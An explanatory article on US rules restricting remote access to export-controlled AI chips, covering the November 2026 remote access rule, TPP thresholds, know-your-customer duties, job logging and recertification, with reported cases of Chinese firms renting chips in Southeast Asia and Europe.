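# Workload identity logging and periodic recertification for large AI training jobs on export-controlled chips

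## How a training job reaches controlled chips, and what the two controls are

Workload identity logging and periodic recertification are two controls on the use of advanced AI chips. Workload identity logging records which person or company is accountable for each large computing job. Periodic recertification means rechecking that a customer qualifies for access, either on a schedule or after a change such as the sale of a company. Both controls concern cases where a company in one country rents computing power from a data center in another and sends its work there over a network.

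The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China on national security grounds. Chinese companies that could not buy those chips have rented them instead, largely in Southeast Asia. A US rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" has restricted this practice since 19 November 2026. It also requires companies along the supply chain to find out who their customers' customers are.

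### Chips, computing power and the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which sort goods into numbered classes. The remote access rule mainly concerns classes 3A090 and 4A090, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Class 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers servers and other computers that contain them. The term "controlled chip" covers both classes.

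In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved sales of certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The more powerful Blackwell generation from Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, stayed off limits, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Most of the rental deals described below involve Blackwell chips, above all the B200.

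BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The calculation doubles the manufacturer's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, because each step contains two operations, and multiplies the result by the number of bits in the numbers being processed (National Law Review, 2026). Nvidia's older H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8 × 1,979, or 15,832. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so a rack of 72 B200s has an aggregate TPP of about 2.6 million.

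TPP describes what chips could do in a second, while the size of a finished training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) recounts that Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set 10^26 operations as the size at which US cloud companies would have to report a foreign customer's training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A B200 can perform 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (its TPP of 36,000 divided by 16). Running continuously at that rate, a cluster of 2,304 B200s would need about 223 days to reach 10^26 operations, and a cluster of 36,000 would need about two weeks. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak rate and take longer. The number of chips a customer rents therefore limits how large its training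 runs can be, but it does not reveal how large any of them was.

In training, a developer sets a model's internal values by running enormous amounts of data through it. A large run can occupy thousands of chips together for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to requests. It consists of many short tasks that an operator can spread over smaller groups of chips. Chinese companies mostly prefer Nvidia's products for training and are turning to Chinese chips for inference, according to a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Either kind of work is called a job once someone submits it to a cluster.

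### From the chip designer to the tenant's client

A lease in Jakarta illustrates the chain because reporters traced nearly every link. The Wall Street Journal published the investigation in November 2025. The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025) listed it that month, and Tom's Hardware retold it in detail in *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The tenant was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health.

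The chain began with Nvidia, which sold the chips in California to Aivres, a server maker. A chip designer knows its direct buyer, and Nvidia goes somewhat further. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* said that Nvidia's staff evaluate and clear every cloud partner before it receives chips, whether directly or through a server maker. This check covers the cloud company and happens before any training job exists.

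Aivres put the chips into 32 racks and sold them for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. According to the Journal's sources, Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat committed to the purchase, so the seller knew the intended user before it shipped the hardware.

Indosat installed the servers at its own site in Jakarta in October 2025. From then on it held the 2,304 chips, whose aggregate TPP of about 83 million is nearly seven times the threshold for the new data center control in the remote access rule. Indosat knew its tenant's name because INF Tech had signed the contract.

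Indosat combined several roles that other projects divide. When BIS revised its licensing program for data centers in January 2025, it allowed for different parties to own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the computer security and use the computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A cloud company may rent its building from a landlord who never learns the names of the cloud company's customers. A reseller may buy computing time in bulk and sell it on, so the reseller knows the customer while another company monitors the hardware.

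The company that runs the machines can see more of a customer's work than any other outsider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. The paper concludes that this would probably let providers develop ways to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate how much computing it used. Providers could not establish which data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A provider that leases out whole servers may see even less, because the tenant then usually runs its own scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, and the provider can see that servers are busy but has no list of jobs.

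Only the tenant fully knows the job, including the model, the data, the purpose, and whether the work is for someone else. If a tenant trains a model for a client or passes on spare capacity, the party that benefits does not appear in any contract with the data center. INF Tech alone signed the Jakarta lease, but representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder also heads the AI institute, reportedly took part in the negotiations. The lease by itself would not show whether the university had used the machines. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls.

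### Why control over shipments leaves the user open

An export control applies when a chip is sold or moved. Heim and Egan compared this with control over cloud access in a comment they submitted to BIS in December 2023. A government can choose which country a chip first goes to, but it has little control over later transfers, and once the chip has left, it cannot monitor or stop its use. A cloud company can check its users repeatedly, measure how much computing each one consumes, and cut off access at any time. Heim and Egan recommended identity checks on the largest users rather than a ban on Chinese customers, arguing that a blanket restriction would cost US cloud companies business, push customers toward less regulated countries, and encourage China to build its own chips.

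Their comparison assumed a US cloud company directly subject to US law, but Indosat is Indonesian. The US government has leverage over a company like that because the American chips remain subject to the EAR after export and because the company wants to buy more of them.

For years the regulations placed few limits on renting chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. That wording did not expressly cover a data center in Malaysia that bought chips for itself and rented them to a Chinese company. Lawyers and chip sellers generally considered such leases legal,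 although BIS now maintains that the 2023 restriction covered some of them from the start.

### What Chinese companies have rented abroad

As the US tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. This was an early sign of renting, but import figures cannot measure it because some of those chips may have been smuggled into China. Reports from 2025 and 2026 on particular deals are more informative.

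In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. *Chinese AI firms ship hard drives abroad to dodge chip curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model, and that the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a local data center. The plan was to build the model there and take it home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry said in June it was verifying the matter. A company using this method doesn't have to move chips across a border, because it can carry the data in and the finished model out as files.

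By November 2025 the practice had reached China's largest technology companies. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were among the companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Such training had grown steadily since April, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. But Chinese companies may not move private data out of the country, so a developer that adapts a model to a local client's records has to do so in China.

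ByteDance has the best-documented leases. Since February 2025 it has rented servers with H100 chips in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud, which investors founded in late 2023. In March 2026 the Journal reported a plan for 500 more racks there, which would hold about 36,000 B200 chips and cost around $2.5 billion. Aolani's hardware was worth roughly $100 million at the time, and Tom's Hardware said it was unclear who would fund the expansion. Aolani said its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them.

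A second ByteDance lease came to light through the paperwork of Nscale, a British cloud company preparing to sell shares in the United States. Nscale rented more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway to Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore company. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary and supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

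In the largest reported deal, Tencent agreed in 2026 to lease about 100,000 chips from the US company Oracle at several sites in Southeast Asia. The five-year lease is worth an estimated $7 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, and neither company has said which chips are involved. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* calculated a price of about $1.60 per chip per hour, well below the going rate for Nvidia's H100, and judged that this fitted a bulk lease of H100-generation chips better than one of B200s. The number of chips alone can mislead, because 100,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 1.6 billion, compared with 3.6 billion for the same number of B200s.

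Renting also extends beyond Southeast Asia and beyond training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, discussed leasing clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe for inference, after the White House said the company had used Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand.

Nearly all of these deals predate the remote access rule, and the market has changed quickly since. Before the rule, Nvidia had told its cloud partners orally that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. After the rule took effect, chip sellers reportedly began to refuse any cloud company that rented even a small share of its capacity to Chinese clients (Leon, *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*).

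Much of this evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to two newspapers, though Nvidia and Aolani confirmed parts of it and Nscale's filings support the Norwegian case. It is enough to establish that renting chips abroad was routine and happened on a large scale, but it is much weaker on what the tenants did with them. The reports give tenants, chip counts and prices, but almost never describe an individual job. They could do so in the Malaysian case only because someone knew what was in the suitcases.

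### Three levels of record and the two controls

That gap in the reporting reflects a difference between three kinds of record, which discussions of "knowing who uses the chips" often treat as one. The Jakarta lease provides an example of each.

| Level of record | What it contains | The Jakarta lease | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Who the customer is, and who owns or controls it | INF Tech, of Shanghai | How much computing the customer uses |
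| Capacity rented | Which chips, how many, where and for how long | 32 racks with 2,304 chips in Jakarta, installed in October 2025 | What ran on the chips, and for whom |
| Individual job | The responsible entity, the chips used, the time and the amount of computing | Nothing public | Whether the entry is true and the list complete |

A capacity record looks the same whether the tenant spent a month on one large training run, on fifty small ones or on a public chatbot, or lent half the machines to a client. Only a record of individual jobs, called a job log, can distinguish these cases. Workload identity logging is meant to produce that log, and if the log is sound, an investigator can use it to find out who ran each job.

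The log can identify a customer only as well as the underlying customer record does. Even if Nscale had logged every job in Norway perfectly, each entry might have named Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, and a reader would still have needed ownership records to connect that company to ByteDance.

Recertification checks whether a customer may still use the chips, because that can change during a long lease. Over the five years of Tencent's lease, for example, a tenant could acquire a new parent company, rent far more capacity than it first requested, or take on clients of its own. The government can also change a tenant's status. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, the US register of organizations that face special export restrictions, when it signed its contract. If BIS added it later, its status would change even though the chips had not moved. A provider that learned of the change could end the company's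 access, which a seller of exported chips cannot do.

Each control partly covers a weakness in the other. If a provider rechecks its customers but doesn't log their jobs, it can confirm that a tenant still qualifies for the chips and miss that the tenant is working for someone who doesn't. Without rechecks, the provider may keep accurate logs for a company that lost its right to use the chips a year ago.

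The remote access rule operates at the first two levels because it depends on who a data center's customers are and how much computing power they can access. No known US rule requires a full log of individual jobs.

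## What the November 2026 US rule requires data centers and suppliers to know

The remote access rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, a company that supplies controlled chips to a data center abroad needs a license if it knows that the data center gives covered companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In practice, a data center that wants American chips has to know its customers and be ready to identify them to its supplier.

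BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the drafting, and that the rule aimed to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments.

### When a supplier needs a license

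Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips are going to a data center that provides or will provide covered companies with access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier with strong reasons to suspect a large Chinese tenant may need a license even without proof.

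The embargoed countries are listed in Country Group D:5. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 of them, including Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Cambodia, but describes the rule as aimed mainly at companies in China.

Besides chips and servers, the section covers related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory, which has its own entry in class 3A090. The EAR normally exempt some foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, under de minimis provisions. According to Holland & Knight, Note 2 to the section removes that exemption when the seller has reason to know, "at any point in the chain", that someone will use the product in a way section 744.24 restricts. In that case, an Asian server maker cannot claim the exemption even if most of its parts came from Asia.

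No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Direct sales of chips to covered companies mostly face a presumption of denial, according to Katten. With BIS's approval, a Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it would almost certainly not get permission to buy.

### How much hardware 12 million TPP is

BIS did not translate the threshold into chips, but National Law Review did so for several common products.

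| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

A tenant crosses the threshold with its 758th H100, which raises the total from 11,984,824 TPP to 12,000,656. Four GB200 racks total about 10.4 million TPP, so a fifth also takes a tenant over the threshold.

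Most of the leases reporters have traced far exceed this threshold. The more than 2,000 B200s that Nscale rented to ByteDance's subsidiary in Norway have an aggregate TPP of at least 72 million, six times the threshold. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would have 108 times the threshold.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS issued in January 2025, never enforced, and has now formally withdrawn. That rule would have let a customer receive chips totaling 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without a license. The new threshold is 45 percent of that figure, but it counts the computing power that covered companies can use, whenever the chips arrived. The earlier allowance counted chips shipped to one buyer during a year, so the buyer could have built up a larger stock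 over several years.

A tenant at the threshold also has much less computing power than a frontier training run uses. Chips with an aggregate TPP of 12 million can perform at most 750,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Running continuously at that rate, they would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked executive order. Because BIS set the limit this low, it is harder for a developer to stay under it by renting a little from each of several providers.

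As worded, the threshold does not depend on how long a company rents the chips. A company that rents 700 H100s for five years stays below it, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it, even though the first could do several hundred times as much computing. An operator can use its contracts and hardware inventory to check whether a customer exceeds the threshold, without knowing how heavily the customer used the chips.

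### Linked sites and separate customers

The operator has to count capacity across "linked data centers" as well as within one building, and a digital connection is enough to link them. The rule defines linked data centers as sites whose networking lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a cloud company gives a Chinese customer access to three GB200 racks in Malaysia and two in Singapore, and runs them as one pool, the total is about 13 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold.

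Many cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so operators will have to decide how connected two sites must be to count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to covered companies from the rest.

The rule is less clear about whether an operator must add separate customers together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent two GB200 racks at the same site. Each has access to about 5.2 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they have 15.6 million. The rule refers to access for "companies", which could mean either the total or each company's share. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes the point as unresolved. Katten advises operators to track the computing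 they allocate to each customer and its affiliates combined. That would catch one company renting through several subsidiaries, but to be safe under either reading, an operator would also need a running total for all covered companies.

### When a new use counts as a transfer

Section 744.24 applies to transactions, and BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay where they are. The section can therefore apply to a data center that already owned its chips.

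Suppose a Norwegian data center operator buys 2,000 B200s for European customers. The purchase requires no license under this section. A year later, the operator rents 400 of them, with an aggregate TPP of 14.4 million, to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. It then needs BIS's authorization, even though it has shipped nothing and may have bought the chips from an intermediary that handled the import.

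WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for data centers abroad that American companies run, so Oracle's American headquarters would not exempt its lease to Tencent. If that lease does consist of 100,000 chips of the H100 generation, it is more than 130 times the threshold.

A prohibited use can also begin even if the operator takes on no new customers. A Chinese tenant with 300 B200s is below the threshold, but adding 40 more brings the total to 12.24 million, which is above it. A takeover can have the same effect, because a European tenant becomes a covered company as soon as it has a parent company in Shanghai.

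According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships chips without a license must notify the recipient that providing covered companies with more than 12 million TPP requires a license. The supplier must also tell the recipient that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain the license. Katten adds that the notice must be in writing and must refer the recipient to BIS's guidance on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it.

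The rule doesn't say how often anyone must repeat those checks. Legal 500 nonetheless reads it as creating a continuing duty to monitor, since a party that learns of a change in use may have to act on it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers should ask whether their procedures can detect such changes after delivery. The legal test for a supplier still depends on what it knows when it makes a sale. Suppliers will therefore often ask a data center about its customers if it buys new chips every few months. They may ask nothing of one that has finished building, which will have to keep track of its customers without being prompted.

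### Customers who work for someone else

Section 744.24 covers computing power that a data center provides "to or for" a covered company. In the rule's explanatory preamble, BIS interprets "for" broadly to include cases where the data center's customer is not a covered company but trains AI models for one, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) for what most people call AI.

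Under this reading, a Singaporean startup with no Chinese owners could bring its data center within the rule by renting 800 H100s and training a model for a client in Shenzhen. The last of BIS's categories is even broader, because a developer can provide a model to a Chinese company long after training ends. If the developer also serves thousands of other clients on the same chips, someone would have to decide how much of the capacity was "for" the Chinese client, and BIS's wording includes no formula for doing so.

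The data center operator has no contract with the Shenzhen client and may never learn its name. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will need to know what their customers do for others, and will amend contracts to get that information. Katten recommends that operators ask customers to state their intended uses, including any model training, and that contracts prohibit use by or resale to covered companies. It also recommends that contracts let operators audit customers, suspend their access and end the agreement. These steps would give the operator grounds to act if it discovered a breach, but it would still depend largely on what the customer told it.

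### What the supplier has to obtain

Under Note 3 to the section, a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge of a prohibited use must obtain "sufficient information" about the data center's KYC checks and be able to provide it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers.

The license threshold applies to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the listed places, but the KYC checks must also consider control and people located there. National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A Chinese investor with a substantial minority stake might therefore appear in the records without making the customer a covered company. However, Holland & Knight thinks BIS may intend the term ultimate parent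 to include control as well as ownership.

The supplier asks the data center for KYC information before the sale. If the answers show that covered companies have or will have access to more than 12 million TPP, the supplier needs a license. If they show that no such access exists or is planned, and nothing else suggests otherwise, the supplier can proceed without a license under this section. If the data center refuses or is unable to provide the information, BIS treats that as a red flag, which creates a presumption that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the red flag before proceeding.

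The presumption applies to inability as well as refusal, so an operator's ignorance does not help the supplier. A data center that sells capacity in bulk to a reseller, for example, may not know who the reseller's customers are. Under Note 3, the supplier must still overcome the presumption or apply for a license, whereas under many other regulations it could say that it had asked and found nothing suspicious. Suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to demand records from operators that BIS could not easily inspect itself, and operators that want more chips have to satisfy their suppliers.

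A separate part of the rule requires licenses for controlled chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. Buyers or end users with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the supplier must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists the contents of these reports:

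- the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users
- the destination and the date
- the product, its classification, its TPP and the quantity

These monthly reports give BIS a record of hardware and companies in the region where most of the known rentals have taken place. They do not cover the jobs that later run on the chips. The exemption does not affect section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could receive chips without a license for the country and still need one for its Chinese tenant.

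### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 exempts only one kind of job. An operator does not need a license for computing power that it provides exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", which BIS defines as a tool designed and used only to "rank, filter, or suggest commercial products, services, or content to users". Online stores use such systems to choose which products to show, and social media companies use them to choose which video to show next. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

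To use the exception, the supplier must file an online report with BIS. According to Katten, the report must identify the customer, state the aggregate TPP provided and describe the checks the supplier carried out.

The exception is hard to verify because the same Nvidia chips can run recommendation systems and train language models, and a company such as ByteDance does both. If ByteDance rented 1,000 B200s for recommendations and used them for a week to train a chatbot, the exception would no longer apply because the use would not be exclusive. The report would look the same, because the customer, the TPP and the earlier checks would not have changed. An operator could detect the change only with some record of the jobs, which the reporting requirement, as Katten describes it, does not include.

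Companies may not be able to rely on the exception for long. Katten notes that BIS says in the preamble that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a license. This seems to contradict the regulation, which contains no such limit, and Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before planning around it.

### The 50 percent test in the older rule

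BIS also used the preamble to reinterpret section 744.23(a)(3), the October 2023 restriction on exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The earlier text gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider located abroad, which would receive the chips itself. BIS now maintains that "for an entity" also covers a company that buys the chips through someone else or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center. It defines a primary user as one with more than 50 percent of the total compute.

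This test can cover a tenant that falls below the new threshold. If a data center has 500 H100s and rents 300 of them to a Chinese company, the tenant has access to only 4.7 million TPP but uses 60 percent of the capacity. Conversely, a Chinese tenant with 1,000 chips in a data center of 36,000 B200s has less than 3 percent of the capacity but three times the 12 million TPP threshold. An operator therefore has to track both how much computing power covered companies can use and their share of the total.

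BIS's phrase "total compute" could refer to the chips a tenant rents or to the work it runs on them. A tenant with 40 percent of the chips might account for more than half of the work if it kept them busy while other customers left theirs idle. A data center could determine the first measure from its contracts, but it would need usage records for the second.

The new reading matters for deals made before November 2026, because BIS says the restriction has always had this meaning and that companies that violated it should disclose this voluntarily. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) had told exporters to keep seeking licenses for chips destined for companies with a D:5 headquarters or parent. It had also told genuine data center operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License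 Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the license requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS's promise not to enforce that rule did not suspend the requirement.

Lawyers have objected more strongly to this part of the rule than to most others. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of past deployments "contestable", and Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) treats it as a retroactive ban on something companies had reason to think was legal. The objection has some merit because the example in the original text was about a company that received chips, not one that rented them. Katten recommends that companies consult a lawyer before disclosing anything.

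### Deadlines for existing customers

Section 744.24 has applied since 19 November 2026, and it contains no permanent exemption for existing customers. A data center that was already providing covered companies with a "significant volume of compute power" has 90 days to obtain a license if it wants to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the license by then, not just a pending application. An operator that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions".

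BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose. WilmerHale thinks the agency probably meant the 12 million TPP threshold, which would be the simplest reading. WilmerHale also notes that BIS did not say which prohibition these licenses would lift. The main requirement applies to transactions, and a data center that keeps serving the same tenant on the same chips may not be making one, so its operator has to apply for a license without being certain what it would authorize.

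Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the licensing deadline. BIS could change the rule in response, but companies must comply in the meantime. Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule had 30 days to arrive under the old conditions.

### What the rule leaves outside

Section 744.24 does not cover data centers inside the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. National Law Review concludes that the section, as written, does not apply to computing rented from an American facility. Leasing 5,000 B200s to a Chinese company would therefore require a license under this section if the chips were in Norway, but not if they were in Texas.

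The rule also does not require a job log. However, an operator would need to know more about the work itself to confirm that a tenant ran only recommender systems, or that an independent developer was not training a model for a Chinese client. The rule makes these facts legally important but does not specify how operators should establish them.

### Reactions and later guidance

Much of the published criticism comes from law firms that advise the industry. Besides the disputed history of section 744.23, they object to the low threshold, the burden of investigating customers' customers, and the unclear rules for adding up computing power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the main provision to be "onerous for companies to apply in practice". WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has legal authority for every part of the rule.

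Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun objected on broader grounds. He called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take necessary measures to protect its interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

Nvidia had begun to supervise its partners more closely before BIS published the rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, cloud companies must join Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official partner status. It is unclear whether Nvidia had long planned such steps or took them because of growing scrutiny. Nvidia also requires that 51 percent of its partners' services go to non-Chinese clients, which closely matches BIS's test for a primary user. But this requirement would not keep a large data center below 12 million TPP,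 because a small fraction of such a facility can exceed that amount.

BIS has so far given companies little help with the unclear terms. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* lists no further guidance on the rule except reporting instructions for companies that want to use the exclusions, and BIS warns that these instructions may change.

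## Legal powers for requiring records and re-verification

The US government could require job logs and recertification through conditions on export licenses, end-use controls, the president's emergency powers or a new law. Chip suppliers could write the same requirements into their contracts with data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and lawyers disagree about how far that act lets it regulate chip rentals.

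| Route | Whom it binds | Chips already installed | Data centers in the US | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License conditions | The license holder, and the buyer through it | Only chips shipped under such a license | No, because nobody exports the chips | Penalties, loss of licenses |
| End-use controls | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips, including foreign operators | Yes, if their use changes | Not under section 744.24 | Penalties, Entity List, loss of future supply |
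| Emergency powers | Mainly US companies and others within US jurisdiction | Yes, if the operator is within reach | Yes | Penalties, blocked transactions |
| Remote Access Security Act (not yet law) | Foreign users and whoever gives them access | Yes | Its wording allows it | ECRA penalties |
| Supplier contracts | Companies that sign them | Yes, if the operator agrees | Yes, if the operator agrees | Ending the contract, refusing further sales |

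### License conditions and the January 2026 rule

A company that needs BIS's permission to export has to accept BIS's terms. BIS could therefore approve a sale on condition that the data center log every large job and recheck its customers each year. The condition would cover only the chips sold under that license, so a data center that bought all its chips before BIS adopted the policy would not have to comply.

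BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China is an example of such conditions. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter must supply nine certifications to have its application reviewed case by case. Without them, BIS presumes that it will refuse. Several concern supply in the United States and the testing of the chips, while four deal directly with who will use them:

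- The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons of mass destruction purposes, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will have remote access.
- The exporter obtains a description of the KYC procedures that the company receiving the chips will use to prevent such access, and submits it to BIS.
- The exporter lists any intended remote users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there.
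- If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter verifies that it will observe these limits. The recipient must also not pass the weights (internal values) of models trained on the chips to users whom the license did not disclose, unless BIS agrees, or give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on them.

The rule requires neither a job log nor periodic recertification. The exporter certifies once, with its application or before shipment, and the rule sets no date for updating the list of users. But BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any method it considers appropriate, so it could check again later.

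The rule requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves the country, but it does not require any outside body to examine the KYC procedures or the list of users. The condition on model weights would be especially hard to check because the recipient does not have to record which models were trained on the chips. If 30 customers had trained models on them, an inspector would first have to identify those models.

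BIS has had little chance to see how these conditions work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approved buyers included firms with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military, according to a New York Times investigation that the article cites. Such ties do not prove that any certification was false, because the rule bars particular users and uses, not every company connected to those users.

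### End-use controls

End-use controls, such as section 744.24, depend on what someone will do with a product, so they can bind companies that never applied for a license, including operators that bought their chips from an importer.

BIS could add logging to such a control by including job records in the information that a supplier must obtain from a data center. It could also act against individual companies, because the remote access rule lets it inform them by letter that they need a license to send specified items to certain persons or destinations. A data center named in such a letter could receive more chips only under a license, and BIS could make logging a condition of that license.

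Violations of ECRA can lead to fines and, if willful, up to 20 years in prison. BIS's practical leverage over a foreign operator with no staff or assets in the United States is mostly its ability to restrict future purchases. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens foreign companies that evade the rule with Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions. It also warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

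Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. An Entity List designation makes it much harder for a company to buy American chips, but it does not remove the chips the company already has.

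### The 2009 and 2014 opinions

When a company asked how the EAR applied to cloud computing, BIS (2009) replied that the regulations did not cover the service of "providing computational capacity", because the provider shipped nothing to the user. BIS also said that a provider did not become an exporter when a customer sent results abroad, and did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

Under the opinion, a provider that sent customers controlled software or technical instructions could still be exporting them. US persons also still needed a license for any service, including computing, that they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

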